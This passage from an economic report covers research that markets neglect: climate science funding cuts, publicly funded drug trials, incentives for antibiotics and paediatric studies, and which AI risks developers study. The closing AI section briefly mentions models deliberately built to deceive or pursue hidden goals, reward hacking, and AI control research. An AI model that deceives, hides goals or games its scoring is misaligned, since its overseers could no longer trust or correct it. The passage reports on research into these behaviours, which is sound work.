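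When companies keep their risk models secret, people who rely on the results have trouble checking them. Florida's insurance regulator funds a public hurricane model, developed by university researchers, partly to check the rates insurers propose. Publishing risk estimates can also provoke opposition. In 2025 Zillow, a large US property website, removed climate-risk scores from its listings after estate agents complained that the scores were inaccurate and hurt sales. The scores came from First Street, a company that combines public data with its own models, and buyers can still follow a link to them.

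### How secure the public funding is

Since January 2025, the US government has stopped using some climate research that it spent decades funding. On his first day back in office, Trump disbanded the working group that calculated the social cost of carbon. Nine days later, the Department of Transportation stopped using the figure, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that in May the White House told all agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage unless a law plainly required it. The White House expected such cases to be "few to none" and justified the change by saying that the uncertainties "are too great", according to Argus Media.

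The damage is uncertain, but leaving it out amounts to guessing that it is zero. Masur and Posner criticise that guess, and it is well below the $44 at the bottom of Rennert's range. An administration that wants to repeal emission limits has much the same reason as an emitter not to count the damage.

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger people, and with it the federal emission limits for vehicles. Trump said this would save $1.3 trillion. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* found that the repeal's costs exceeded its savings in the EPA's own analysis. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the independent research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the repeal for cars and other light vehicles will cost Americans more than $800 billion over 25 years, but outside researchers cannot make an agency use their estimates.

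A 1990 law requires the government to send Congress a review of climate research, the National Climate Assessment, at least every four years. The next is due in 2027. The law does not protect the assessment's writers, and in April 2025 the administration dismissed all of them, more than 400 people, and cancelled the contract for the research programme's coordination office. The office cost $8.1 million in 2020, about 0.3% of what the agencies spent on the research.

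The administration later revived the programme under a new director, Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who has often criticised mainstream climate science. In *New Leader of Major US Climate Program Doesn’t Believe the Science*, Green quotes a White House spokesperson who said that the programme had served "political agendas instead of sound science" and that the administration would restore its legal role. In August 2026 the programme proposed amending the 2023 assessment to describe its highest-emission scenarios as implausible and to stop agencies from using them.

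The proposal to amend the Fifth National Climate Assessment has some scientific basis. *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that scientists already considered the scenario known as RCP8.5 implausible and planned to drop it from the next international report. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), the climate scientist Kopp agrees that such scenarios should not be used to forecast what will happen if policies stay the same. He still wants the proposal withdrawn, because he thinks the scenarios should be reconsidered in the next assessment, with its usual expert review. The programme did not consult the people who wrote the report it wants to amend.

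The administration also took down the website that held the assessments. In 2025 NOAA stopped updating its database of disasters that cost at least $1 billion, and in 2026 it stopped coordinating its annual report on the Arctic. The National Academy of Sciences, which is independent of the government, removed a chapter on climate science from its website in August 2026 after Trump attacked it. The chapter was part of a reference manual for judges, and the Academy says it is reviewing how the chapter was written.

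The funding itself has been harder to cut, because Congress controls it. The administration asked for NASA's science budget to fall by nearly half in 2026, and Congress rejected most of the cut. The overall loss to climate research is difficult to estimate because the programme has not reported its total spending for any year after 2023.

Scientists outside government have replaced some of what was lost. The nonprofit Climate Central has revived the disaster database. According to UA.News' *Dismissed scientists in the US publish climate change report*, researchers have rebuilt the closed climate.gov website at a new address and published the first paper in a collection that reviews climate science since 2023. The collection does not replace the official assessment, and it still depends on data that mostly comes from governments. Volunteers cannot keep a fleet of satellites running. If one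 satellite fails before its replacement is in orbit, no later spending can recover the missing measurements, and scientists may never be able to match the new record exactly to the old one.

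## Drug trials that no company will pay for

A regulator can make a company test a new drug by keeping it off the market until the results are in, but it has much less power after approval. Doctors can then prescribe the drug for other diseases, or choose it over a cheaper rival, even if no one has tested whether they should. Companies spend heavily on trials, but they tend to neglect four kinds of drug research, and the remedy for each depends on why they neglect it.

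| Neglected research | Why companies don't pay | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| New uses for off-patent drugs | Every manufacturer of the drug shares the gain | Publicly funded trials |
| Comparisons between drugs on sale | The seller of the more expensive drug can only lose | Publicly funded trials |
| Trials that take many years | The patent runs down before sales begin | Faster measures of success, grants, or protection that starts at approval |
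| Drugs for poor or restricted markets | Sales are too low even with a patent | Grants and guaranteed rewards |

### New uses for old drugs

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that many companies make, and doctors have used it to reduce inflammation since around 1960. As with metformin, a company that proved a new use for it would have had to share the extra sales with its rivals. When covid reached Britain in 2020, doctors disagreed about whether steroids would help or harm patients. In March, researchers at Oxford started RECOVERY, a publicly funded trial that tested several existing drugs at once in hospitals across the UK. They randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and compared them with 4,321 who received usual care.

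Within 28 days, 22.9% of the patients assigned to dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of the others. The benefit was largest for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it, or about one death prevented for every eight patients treated. Patients who needed no extra oxygen did slightly worse on the drug, possibly by chance, so the trial gave doctors no reason to prescribe it to them.

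The trial's initial grant was £2.1 million, and a course of the drug cost about £5. If preventing a death is worth £100,000, a deliberately low figure, the grant paid for itself once the drug had prevented 21 deaths, which required treating roughly 170 patients on ventilators. This leaves out the time of the hospital staff who enrolled patients, but the trial would still have been very good value at several times the cost.

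RECOVERY was cheap partly because staff recorded only a few facts about each patient and the researchers took the rest from health records. It also changed practice at once. On the day the researchers announced the result, the health service told hospitals to use the drug. RECOVERY had advantages that few trials share. Its patients recovered or died within weeks, no company was promoting a rival treatment, and one organisation ran almost all the hospitals.

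### Comparisons between drugs on sale

Suppose a company sells $1 billion a year of a drug that most doctors already believe is better than an older, cheaper one. A trial that confirmed this would add perhaps $50 million a year to its sales, while one that contradicted it would reduce them by $400 million. Even if the company is 80% sure that its drug is better, running the trial would lower its expected sales by $40 million a year, on top of the cost of the trial itself. The manufacturers of the older drug would gain if the trial favored it, but any one of them that paid for the trial would have to share the gain with the others.

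The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a comparison of this kind, called ALLHAT, in the 1990s. The patients were aged 55 or over and had high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease. The trial compared chlorthalidone, an old and cheap thiazide diuretic that makes the body pass more salt and water, with three newer types of drug. The researchers stopped testing one of these, doxazosin, when patients taking it had more heart and circulation problems than those on chlorthalidone. That left 33,357 patients on chlorthalidone, amlodipine or lisinopril. According to *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention*, the trial took eight years and cost $102 million. Companies do sometimes help fund such trials, and Pfizer, which sold two of the drugs, contributed some of the money for this one.

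The newer drugs, amlodipine and lisinopril, were no better than the diuretic chlorthalidone at preventing heart attacks. *Mortality and Morbidity Among Individuals With Hypertension Receiving a Diuretic, ACE Inhibitor* reports that between 11.3 and 11.5 of every 100 patients in each group had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease within six years. Overall death rates did not differ significantly either. But more patients developed heart failure on amlodipine than on chlorthalidone, and patients on lisinopril had more heart failure and more strokes.

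The result came out in December 2002 to wide publicity, and national guidelines soon recommended thiazides as the first choice for most patients. But studies cited in *Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010* found that thiazide use for new patients rose by only 5–10%. *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention* calls the change in routine practice "insubstantial".

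Norway had more success with a rule that the state would cover the cost only if doctors prescribed thiazides first. *The Effects of Mandatory Prescribing of Thiazides for Newly Treated, Uncomplicated Hypertension* followed 61 medical practices and found that the share of new patients who received a thiazide rose from about 10% to 25%, though three-quarters still received something else. A funder planning a comparison trial should therefore find out beforehand whether insurers or hospitals will change what they pay for.

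ALLHAT may have paid for itself. If switching to a thiazide saved $100 per patient per year, the trial would break even once about 100,000 patients had switched for ten years. But the price gap did not last, because generic lisinopril reached American pharmacies in 2002, the year of the results, and generic amlodipine followed in 2007. The same results would have saved far more money in the mid-1990s, so a public funder has good reason to start comparison trials while the expensive drug still has years of patent protection left.

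The conflict of interest was even clearer with two drugs for wet macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Genentech made both. Ranibizumab, which it sold for use in the eye, cost about $2,000 a dose. Bevacizumab, a closely related cancer drug, cost about $50 when pharmacists divided it into doses small enough for an eye. If a trial showed that the two worked equally well, Genentech would lose about $1,950 in sales for each dose that doctors switched.

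The US National Eye Institute funded CATT, a trial that compared ranibizumab and bevacizumab in about 1,200 patients. After a year of monthly injections, patients could read 8.5 more letters on an eye chart with ranibizumab and 8.0 more with bevacizumab, a difference too small to matter. Serious medical problems were somewhat more common with bevacizumab, but many were conditions that doctors do not associate with this type of drug. *Treatment Options for Age-Related Macular Degeneration* gives the yearly drug cost in the trial as $23,400 for ranibizumab and $595 for bevacizumab. Moving 1,000 patients to the cheaper drug would save almost $23 million a year.

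Not all of that saving is due to the trial. *Antivascular Endothelial Growth Factor Agents for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration* notes that American eye doctors already used bevacizumab more than any other drug for the disease, based on small studies. For patients already receiving it, CATT was valuable mainly because it could have shown that the cheap drug was worse at preserving their sight. The trial probably also made it harder for a drug company to frighten doctors away from bevacizumab. In 2014 Italy's competition authority fined Roche, which owns Genentech, and Novartis, which sold ranibizumab outside the United States, about €180 million for colluding to make bevacizumab seem more dangerous than it was.

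The result of comparing drugs in one disease may not hold in another. LEAVO, a later British trial, tested the same two drugs and a third, aflibercept, in patients with a blocked vein in the retina. *Cost Effectiveness of Ranibizumab vs Aflibercept vs Bevacizumab* reports that the trial did not establish that bevacizumab was as good for eyesight. Bevacizumab was still the best value, because patients had a similar overall quality of life on all three drugs and the total cost over 100 weeks was £6,292 with bevacizumab and £13,014 with ranibizumab.

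### The hormone trial and its estimated return

The Women's Health Initiative tested drugs that millions of women were already taking. In the early 1990s, many doctors believed that hormone therapy after menopause protected women's hearts, because women who took it had less heart disease. But those women tended to be richer and healthier to begin with. Wyeth, the leading manufacturer, paid for a trial in women who already had heart disease, since a good result could have given it a valuable new marketing claim. The trial ended in 1998 and found no overall benefit. Wyeth had much less reason to test whether healthy women should stop taking its pills.

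The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran two trials of hormone therapy as part of the Women's Health Initiative. Between 1993 and 1998, one trial enrolled 16,608 women aged 50–79, who took either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, according to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*. The NIH ended it early, after an average of 5.6 years, because the hormones had raised the risk of breast cancer. The other trial, which tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, also ended early. Oestrogen raised their risk of stroke and did not protect the heart.

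Large numbers of women stopped taking the combination. *Economic return from the Women's Health Initiative estrogen plus progestin clinical trial* (2014) compares what happened up to 2012 with a model in which use continued as it had before the trial. By this estimate, the trial led to 4.3 million fewer users. It prevented 126,000 cases of breast cancer and 76,000 of cardiovascular disease, but caused 263,000 extra fractures, because the hormones strengthen bones. The trial cost $260 million, and its estimated net return was $37.1 billion (95% range $23.1 billion to $51.2 billion), or about $140 for every dollar spent. This estimate values a year of life in full health at $100,000.

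The range reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs but not about its main assumption, which is that without the trial, women would have kept taking the hormones. Other evidence might have persuaded some of them to stop. The institute that funded the trial also funded the estimate. But if only a tenth of the benefit were real, the trial would still have returned $14 for every dollar.

Doctors applied the trial's result too widely. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* points out that the women in the trial were 63 on average, and most were more than ten years past their last period. The trial also tested only one type of progestin. Women in their early fifties who want relief from hot flushes may face a different balance of benefits and risks, but many of them stopped treatment anyway. The economic estimate leaves out the harm to those who would have been better off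 continuing, except for any extra fractures the model captures. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from most hormone replacement products.

Treatment changed too little after ALLHAT's result and probably too much after the hormone result. One reason may be that patients hear a warning about cancer directly, while advice to prescribe a cheaper pill only works if doctors change their habits.

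### Trials that outlast the patent

A US drug patent lasts 20 years from the date the company applies for it, and companies generally apply before they test the drug in people. A longer trial therefore leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. If a company applies on the day the trial begins, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protection and an 18-year trial leaves two. The law lets companies recover up to five years of lost time, as long as they end up with no more than 14 years of protection after approval. With the full five years added, the 18-year trial would leave seven.

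These lengths come from two real prostate cancer trials compared in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015). A trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread took three years, while one for cancer confined to the prostate took 18. The second took longer mainly because researchers usually have to wait until enough patients have died to tell whether a treatment lengthens life, and that takes longer when patients have a better chance of survival.

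Budish, Roin and Williams collected cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and grouped them by type of cancer and how far it had spread. They used each group's five-year survival rate to estimate how long a trial would take. Groups with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% less investment in research. Researchers ran more than 12,000 trials for cancers that had come back and only about 500 for preventing cancer.

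Two further comparisons make the length of trials a more convincing explanation for why companies prefer very ill patients, though companies could have other reasons, since those patients may accept harsher side effects and their insurers may accept higher prices. In blood cancers, doctors can often judge a treatment from blood and bone marrow tests without waiting to see how long patients live, and companies did not avoid the groups with better survival. The pattern was also weaker in publicly funded trials, whose funders do not depend on a patent.

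Budish, Roin and Williams estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. Valuing each year of life at $100,000, that loss comes to $89 billion. They assume that extra trials would have improved survival about as much as existing research did. The estimate could be too high if companies had already tried the best ideas for early cancers, but even a much smaller loss would justify a lot of spending on trials.

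One of three proposed remedies is for regulators to accept a faster measure of success, known as a surrogate endpoint, such as whether a tumour shrinks. This costs little and helps with every future trial of the same disease, but a surrogate may not predict whether patients live longer. The FDA allowed Genentech to sell bevacizumab for breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed the growth of tumours, then withdrew permission in 2011 after further trials did not show that patients lived longer. Research to check whether a surrogate predicts survival is a good candidate for public money because every company in the field can use the results.

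Governments can pay for long trials directly. In the 1990s, the US National Cancer Institute funded a trial to test whether tamoxifen, an old breast cancer drug, could prevent the disease. Among 13,388 women at high risk, tamoxifen roughly halved the number of invasive breast cancers. Few eligible women have since taken it for prevention, partly because it also raises the risk of blood clots and cancer of the womb.

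The last remedy is to start the period of protection when a drug goes on sale, so that a long trial doesn't shorten it. This only works if the patent was what kept companies from running long trials. Managers who care mostly about the next few years will neglect an 18-year trial however long the protection lasts afterwards.

### A law that reassigns the study when a company declines

About two-thirds of the drugs that American doctors prescribed for children in the mid-2000s had no label based on studies in children, according to GAO's *Pediatric Drug Research* (2007). Doctors often estimated a child's dose from body weight, but later trials showed that this method was frequently wrong. Children use fewer medicines than adults, so a company gains little from testing a drug in children, and a bad result could reduce its sales.

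Congress has tried both a reward and an order. Since 1997 a company that completes the studies the FDA asks for can get six more months without generic competition, on all sales of the drug, including those to adults. Since 2003 the FDA has also been able to require studies in children for many new drugs. Neither does much for an old drug that already has generic competitors. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 added a procedure for those. In its current form, which OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 284M* sets out in full, it works as follows:

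1. The NIH publishes a list of the most important gaps in children's medicine and revises it every three years. It can propose a study of any off-patent drug that needs one.
2. The FDA can then send a written request for the study to every company with approval to sell the drug.
3. If no company responds within 30 days, the NIH has to invite universities, hospitals and other research bodies to propose how they would do it. A company that passed up its first chance cannot bid.
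4. The researchers hand over all their data, and the NIH publishes their report within 90 days.
5. The FDA has 180 days to review the results and negotiate a new label with the manufacturers. If a manufacturer refuses, an advisory committee considers the dispute. The FDA can eventually declare the drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

Taxpayers pay only after the manufacturers have had a chance to do the study, so public money is unlikely to replace private money. The result also reaches doctors through the label, even if the manufacturers would rather not change it.

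Between 2002 and 2005, companies agreed to 173 of the FDA's 214 requests (81%) for drugs that still had exclusivity, but to only one of its 16 requests (6%) for off-patent drugs. The two groups of drugs differ in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the reward of six months of extra sales.

GAO also found that the procedure depended on its funding. The NIH paid for studies in response to seven of the 15 declined requests, at an expected cost of $52.5 million, or an average of $7.5 million each. The most expensive, at $17.4 million, was a study of lithium for children with bipolar disorder. When a company declined to study a drug that still had exclusivity, the FDA could refer the drug to a charitable foundation that supports the NIH. The FDA referred nine drugs, but by the end of 2005 the foundation had not funded a study of any of them. It had raised only $4.13 million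 for such studies.

The studies also took much longer than the NIH expected. It planned to finish the lithium study in 2008, but the FDA's *NIH Funded Pediatric Labeling Changes for drugs studied under the 409i process* dates the new label to October 2018. By 2016 the FDA had changed the labels of only three drugs through this procedure. It changed seven more over the next few years. The FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act* attributes these changes largely to the Pediatric Trials Network, a permanent group of research sites that the NIH set up in 2010. The NIH already funded 13 paediatric research units before then, but they ran the studies of only two of the first seven off-patent drugs.

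The Duke Clinical Research Institute, which runs the network, reported more than 13,500 participants, 54 studies and 26 label changes when it won a third contract. Some of the changes are important for very sick children. Newborns with herpes infections, for example, need more acyclovir than the old label recommended. Other changes mainly confirm existing practice. Researchers found that obese children who take the epilepsy drug oxcarbazepine do not need a different dose.

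The NIH compared lorazepam with diazepam, an older drug, in children with prolonged seizures and could not show that lorazepam was better. A manufacturer would never want to pay for that result. Lorazepam's label now says that the trial failed to establish that the drug works for these children. Because the two drugs stopped seizures about equally often, doctors can reasonably choose whichever is easier to store or give.

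Congress authorised $200 million for the programme in 2008 but has authorised only $25 million a year since 2013, most recently for 2026 to 2028. If the NIH had spent $25 million in each of the network's first 15 years, each of the 26 label changes would have cost about $14 million. That seems reasonable for a drug that hundreds of thousands of children take, but less so for a rarely used one. Money is also the main limit on what the programme can do. NICHD, the NIH institute in charge, reports in *Accomplishments* that it has identified more than 200 drugs or treatments as priorities for study and funded just over 45 trials.

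### Patients who cannot pay, and drugs the law restricts

A patent is worth little if the patients who need a drug are poor. Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease of rural Africa, is usually fatal without treatment, but a company could not recover the cost of developing a drug by selling it to the people who catch the disease. DNDi, a nonprofit funded by governments and charities, developed the drug fexinidazole with the French company Sanofi. In the main trial, 91% of patients recovered on fexinidazole and 98% on the existing treatment. But patients can take fexinidazole as tablets, which many of them needed because remote clinics struggle to give the infusions that the older treatment requires.

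Since 2007, the United States has rewarded companies that win approval for a drug against certain tropical diseases with a voucher for a faster FDA review of any other drug. This costs taxpayers very little, because the company can sell the voucher to another company with a potential bestseller. The law originally allowed vouchers for drugs already in use abroad. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics received one for miltefosine, which doctors in other countries had used against the parasitic disease leishmaniasis for years, and sold it for $125 million. The voucher rewarded Knight for getting American approval but paid for very little new research. Congress later tightened the rules.

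The psychedelic drugs psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, and MDMA, also known as ecstasy, are old molecules that nobody can patent as new. Most governments also ban them, so researchers need special licences and secure storage. For decades the NIH would not pay for trials of psychedelics as treatments. In 2021 it made its first such grant in about 50 years, roughly $4 million for a trial of psilocybin to help people stop smoking.

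MAPS, a charity, used donations to pay for most of the development of MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Its two main trials had 90 and 104 participants. In the second, 71% of those who took MDMA with therapy no longer met the definition of the disorder, compared with 48% who had therapy and a placebo. Most participants could tell which they had taken, so their expectations may have influenced the result. The FDA declined to approve the drug in 2024 and asked for another trial, which a donor-funded project could not easily afford.

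The case for publicly funding psilocybin trials is weaker than the lack of a patent on the molecule suggests. US law gives five years of exclusive sales to the first company that wins approval for an active ingredient the FDA has never approved before, even if chemists have known it for a century. Compass Pathways, which has also patented a crystalline form of psilocybin, has run large trials. In June 2025 it reported that a single dose reduced symptoms of depression by 3.6 points more than a placebo on a 60-point scale. Public funders could add more by studying questions that Compass has no reason to study, such as whether a cheaper form of the drug works as well.

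### Paying for antibiotics

Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic as doctors use it, so hospitals should keep a new one in reserve until older drugs fail. That protects patients but leaves its maker with hardly any sales. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* describes holding drugs back as "not a viable commercial model for companies". Achaogen, an American company, received more than $100 million from the US government for its research and won approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in 2018, but filed for bankruptcy the following year.

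CARB-X, based at Boston University, is the largest source of push funding for early antibiotic research. It gets most of its money from the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Since 2016 it has supported more than 100 projects, around 20 of which have reached tests in people. The UK has tried a pull incentive instead, paying a fixed annual fee for access to an antibiotic. The fee is based mainly on the drug's value to the health service and doesn't change with how much of it hospitals use.

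Suppose that one early project in 20 leads to an antibiotic, that each early project costs $20 million, and that bringing the successful one to market costs another $300 million. Each new antibiotic then costs $700 million, including the failed projects. If hospitals buy only $100 million worth, no company will start a project.

Grants for all the early projects would cost $400 million, but the company with the promising drug would still have to spend $300 million to earn $100 million. It would stop developing the drug, or go bankrupt like Achaogen. A reward of $600 million would close the whole gap, and taxpayers would pay it only if the drug worked. But if investors spend the early money ten years before the reward and want a return of 10% a year, they need just over $1 billion back on that $400 million, so the reward has to be about $1.2 billion.

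A government that can borrow at 3% has lower financing costs than private investors while it waits for results. It could fund the early projects for about $540 million, including ten years of interest, and then offer a $200 million reward. The total, about $740 million, is well below the cost of relying on a reward alone. The saving depends on officials choosing projects about as well as investors would, and doubt about this is the usual argument for pull incentives. The saving may also disappear if grants keep hopeless projects going.

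The UK's pilot had two contracts, one with the Japanese company Shionogi (NHS England, *Provision of a New Antimicrobial to the NHS in England*, 2022) and one with Pfizer (NHS England, *Provision of an Existing Antimicrobial to the NHS in England*, 2022). Each ran from July 2022 to June 2025 and was worth about £10 million a year. The health service judged the pilot a success, and in 2024 it invited bids for UK-wide contracts due to run from April 2026 to March 2030. NHS England's *Evaluation of antibiotic products for antimicrobial subscription model scheme* (2026) covers an agreement for NICE, which assesses whether medicines are good value, to help evaluate the drugs in the tender.

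The pilot showed that a health service can put a value on an antibiotic and pay for it without buying more of it. It could not test whether such payments lead to new antibiotics, because both companies had already developed their drugs. A company that started a project in 2022 because of the scheme would probably still be years from approval.

One country's fee is also too small to persuade a company to develop an antibiotic. Kevin Outterson, who runs CARB-X, estimated in 2021 that a new antibiotic would need about $3 billion in worldwide subscription payments to be worth developing. Ten years of UK fees at the pilot's rate would provide around 4% of that. Other countries can benefit from the UK's payments without paying themselves, so they have the same reason not to contribute as companies deciding whether to fund a trial of a generic drug they all make.

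### Would better exclusivity be cheaper?

Companies responded strongly to the offer of six months of exclusivity for studying drugs in children, which suggests an alternative to public trials. Governments could give any company that proves a new use for an old drug the exclusive right to sell it for that use. The company would pay for the research even if it failed, so it would have reason to choose the most promising uses, and taxpayers would not have to trust a committee to pick the right trials.

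The obstacle is enforcement, because a pharmacist usually can't tell why a doctor has prescribed a pill. Benjamin Roin, a legal scholar who co-wrote the work on missing markets, has proposed using electronic prescriptions that record the diagnosis. An insurer could then pay the higher price only when a patient had the disease the drug was newly proven to treat. This could make some of those markets work, though doctors would have a reason to record a different diagnosis to save their patients money.

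Patients and insurers, however, pay for exclusivity through higher prices, and the amount depends on the drug's sales, not on the cost or value of the research. Li and colleagues studied nine drugs whose manufacturers had earned the six-month extension for children's studies. They estimated in 2007 that the research the FDA requested typically cost about $12 million per drug, and that the extension was worth $134 million to the company after its costs. The return ranged from a loss to more than 70 times the investment. The NIH's early studies of off-patent drugs cost $7.5 million each on average. The drugs and trials were different, but paying directly for the research on the bestsellers would have been far cheaper than extending their exclusivity.

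Giving a company exclusivity in exchange for a trial can go badly, as it did with colchicine. Doctors had long used the drug against gout, and Americans paid about nine cents a pill for versions the FDA had never formally approved. In 2009 the FDA approved one company's version after a short trial in fewer than 200 gout patients, and gave it three years of exclusivity for that use. The trial usefully found that a low dose worked as well as a high one with fewer side effects, but the price rose to $4.85 a pill as the FDA removed the other versions from the market. For someone who takes two a day, that is about $3,500 more a year. If 10,000 people took it at that rate for three years, they and their insurers would pay over $100 million extra, enough to run the trial many times over.

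A shorter or better-designed exclusive right could reduce this waste. Regulators could cap the price, or end the protection once the company had earned a fixed multiple of what it spent. For a new use of an old drug, either might well be better than waiting for a public trial that nobody funds. But no form of exclusivity would have given a company reason to fund CATT or the hormone trial, because the most valuable finding either could produce was that patients should buy less of the company's product.

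## Which AI risks developers study and which they leave

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have reason to study some of the risks of their products. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, and one that leaks private data can get its developer sued. But like chemical companies, developers have much less reason to study harms that fall on other people, take years to appear or are hard to trace to one company.

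The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, calls this a typical market failure. It gives the example of an AI system that lets people make sexual images of someone without their consent, where the harm falls on the victim and not on the developer. It adds that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. These are mainly arguments about incentives, so they need checking against what developers study.

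### Sorting the questions

| Question | What a developer gains from the answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give correct answers and follow instructions? | More customers | Developers study it |
| Can an attacker trick it into misbehaving? | Sales to cautious businesses, fewer scandals | Developers study it but may not publish |
| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | A lower risk of a disaster that ruins the company | Developers study it |
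| Does it harm people who don't use it, for example through fraud? | Little, unless someone traces the harm | Developers do little |
| Does using it for years make people dependent or less skilled? | Possibly bad news about a popular feature | Developers do little |
| What happens when different companies' systems interact? | A small share of the benefit | Developers do little |
| Which company's model is safest? | Better sales for the winner only | Developers do little |

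AI-assisted weapons are an important exception to the rule that companies neglect harm to outsiders. Most victims of a biological attack would never have used the model that helped the attacker. But investigators would want to identify that model, and the company that made it could be ruined if they did. Developers may still spend too little on this risk, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, however much harm the attack causes.

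Even when customers care about safety, they may not pay the developer enough to fix a problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice. Bad advice damages the agencies' reputations, but the developer gains from a safer model only through the fee it can negotiate. Suppose a fix would save ten agencies $100,000 each and cost the developer $600,000. The fix is worth $1 million to the agencies, but if the developer can charge them only half of that, it would lose $100,000 by making it.

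Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little in safety for this reason, but that the competing businesses generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers minor accidents but not catastrophes.

Harm from interactions between automated systems is hard to attribute to anyone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to each other in ways nobody had predicted, and the US stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could cause similar problems when they interact. If two companies' agents cause a loss together, each company can blame the other.

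Studies that compare developers' models have the same problem as trials that compare two drugs already on sale, because at least one company will dislike the result. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models and published the results. Either company can refuse to do so again, and a developer that expects to come last has good reason to refuse.

### What developers publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety or reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, such as "clinician" and "misinformation". When a paper had authors from several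 institutions, they divided credit for it among those institutions.

By this count, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered any of the high-risk areas. The difference depends heavily on the topic, as these rates calculated from their counts show:

| Topic | Companies' papers per 1,000 | Universities' papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 16 | 8 |
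| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, addiction and similar effects | 4 | 4 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. This fits their incentives, because invented facts annoy customers, while misinformation mostly harms people other than the customers who produce it.

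Commercial incentives explain less of the neglect of research on persuasion and addiction, because universities neglected these topics just as much and have no product to protect. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. One likely reason is that only developers have full records of how people use their chatbots over months. Strauss and colleagues argue that developers keep these records private because they fear lawsuits and competition.

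A keyword search is crude. The search for persuasion and addiction also picked up papers on "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in the way its developer scores it. Many of the papers in the table are not about safety, including about three-quarters of those on medicine. The count also misses later work. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week randomised trial of how chatbot use affects loneliness, with nearly 1,000 participants. Developers therefore study some effects on users, although four weeks is too short to show the effects of years of use.

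Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked more narrowly at research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They found 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024:

- 39% were about using human feedback in training, where people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer.
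- 24% were about interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model.
- 13% were about making models reliable in unusual situations or under attack.
- 11% were about testing models for dangerous abilities.

None was mainly about interactions between AI systems, though DeepMind had published related work that the search missed.

Delaney and colleagues asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does all three. They expected companies to keep neglecting three areas: interactions between AI systems, fundamentally safer ways to build AI, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it. A company that builds a deceptive model could alarm the public and invite regulation. It could also make itself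 easier to sue, as a chemical company can by testing its product.

The prediction about model organisms has not held up well. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged teams of researchers to find it. Companies also took up "control", which means preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on control but expected companies to do somewhat more work on it. By 2025 Google DeepMind had endorsed the approach.

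Their prediction about safer ways to build AI looks better supported, at least for the field as a whole. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, a theoretical approach to designing safer systems, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Research on understanding models fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Research on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%, as companies put chatbots into wide use.

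These falling shares do not necessarily mean fewer papers, because the field has grown quickly. *Brainrot* (2026) counted about 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. It finds that information hazards are the largest topic and argues that researchers still overlook addiction and the loss of skills.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies with a framework, more than double the number a year earlier. The 2026 edition lists the risks that 12 of these frameworks cover. Eleven include biological or chemical weapons and 11 include cyberattacks, but only three include manipulation or persuasion. None includes users' long-term dependence on AI or interactions with other companies' systems.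 The frameworks are mainly meant for extreme dangers, so a company could still be studying risks that its framework omits.

### What specialists want someone to study

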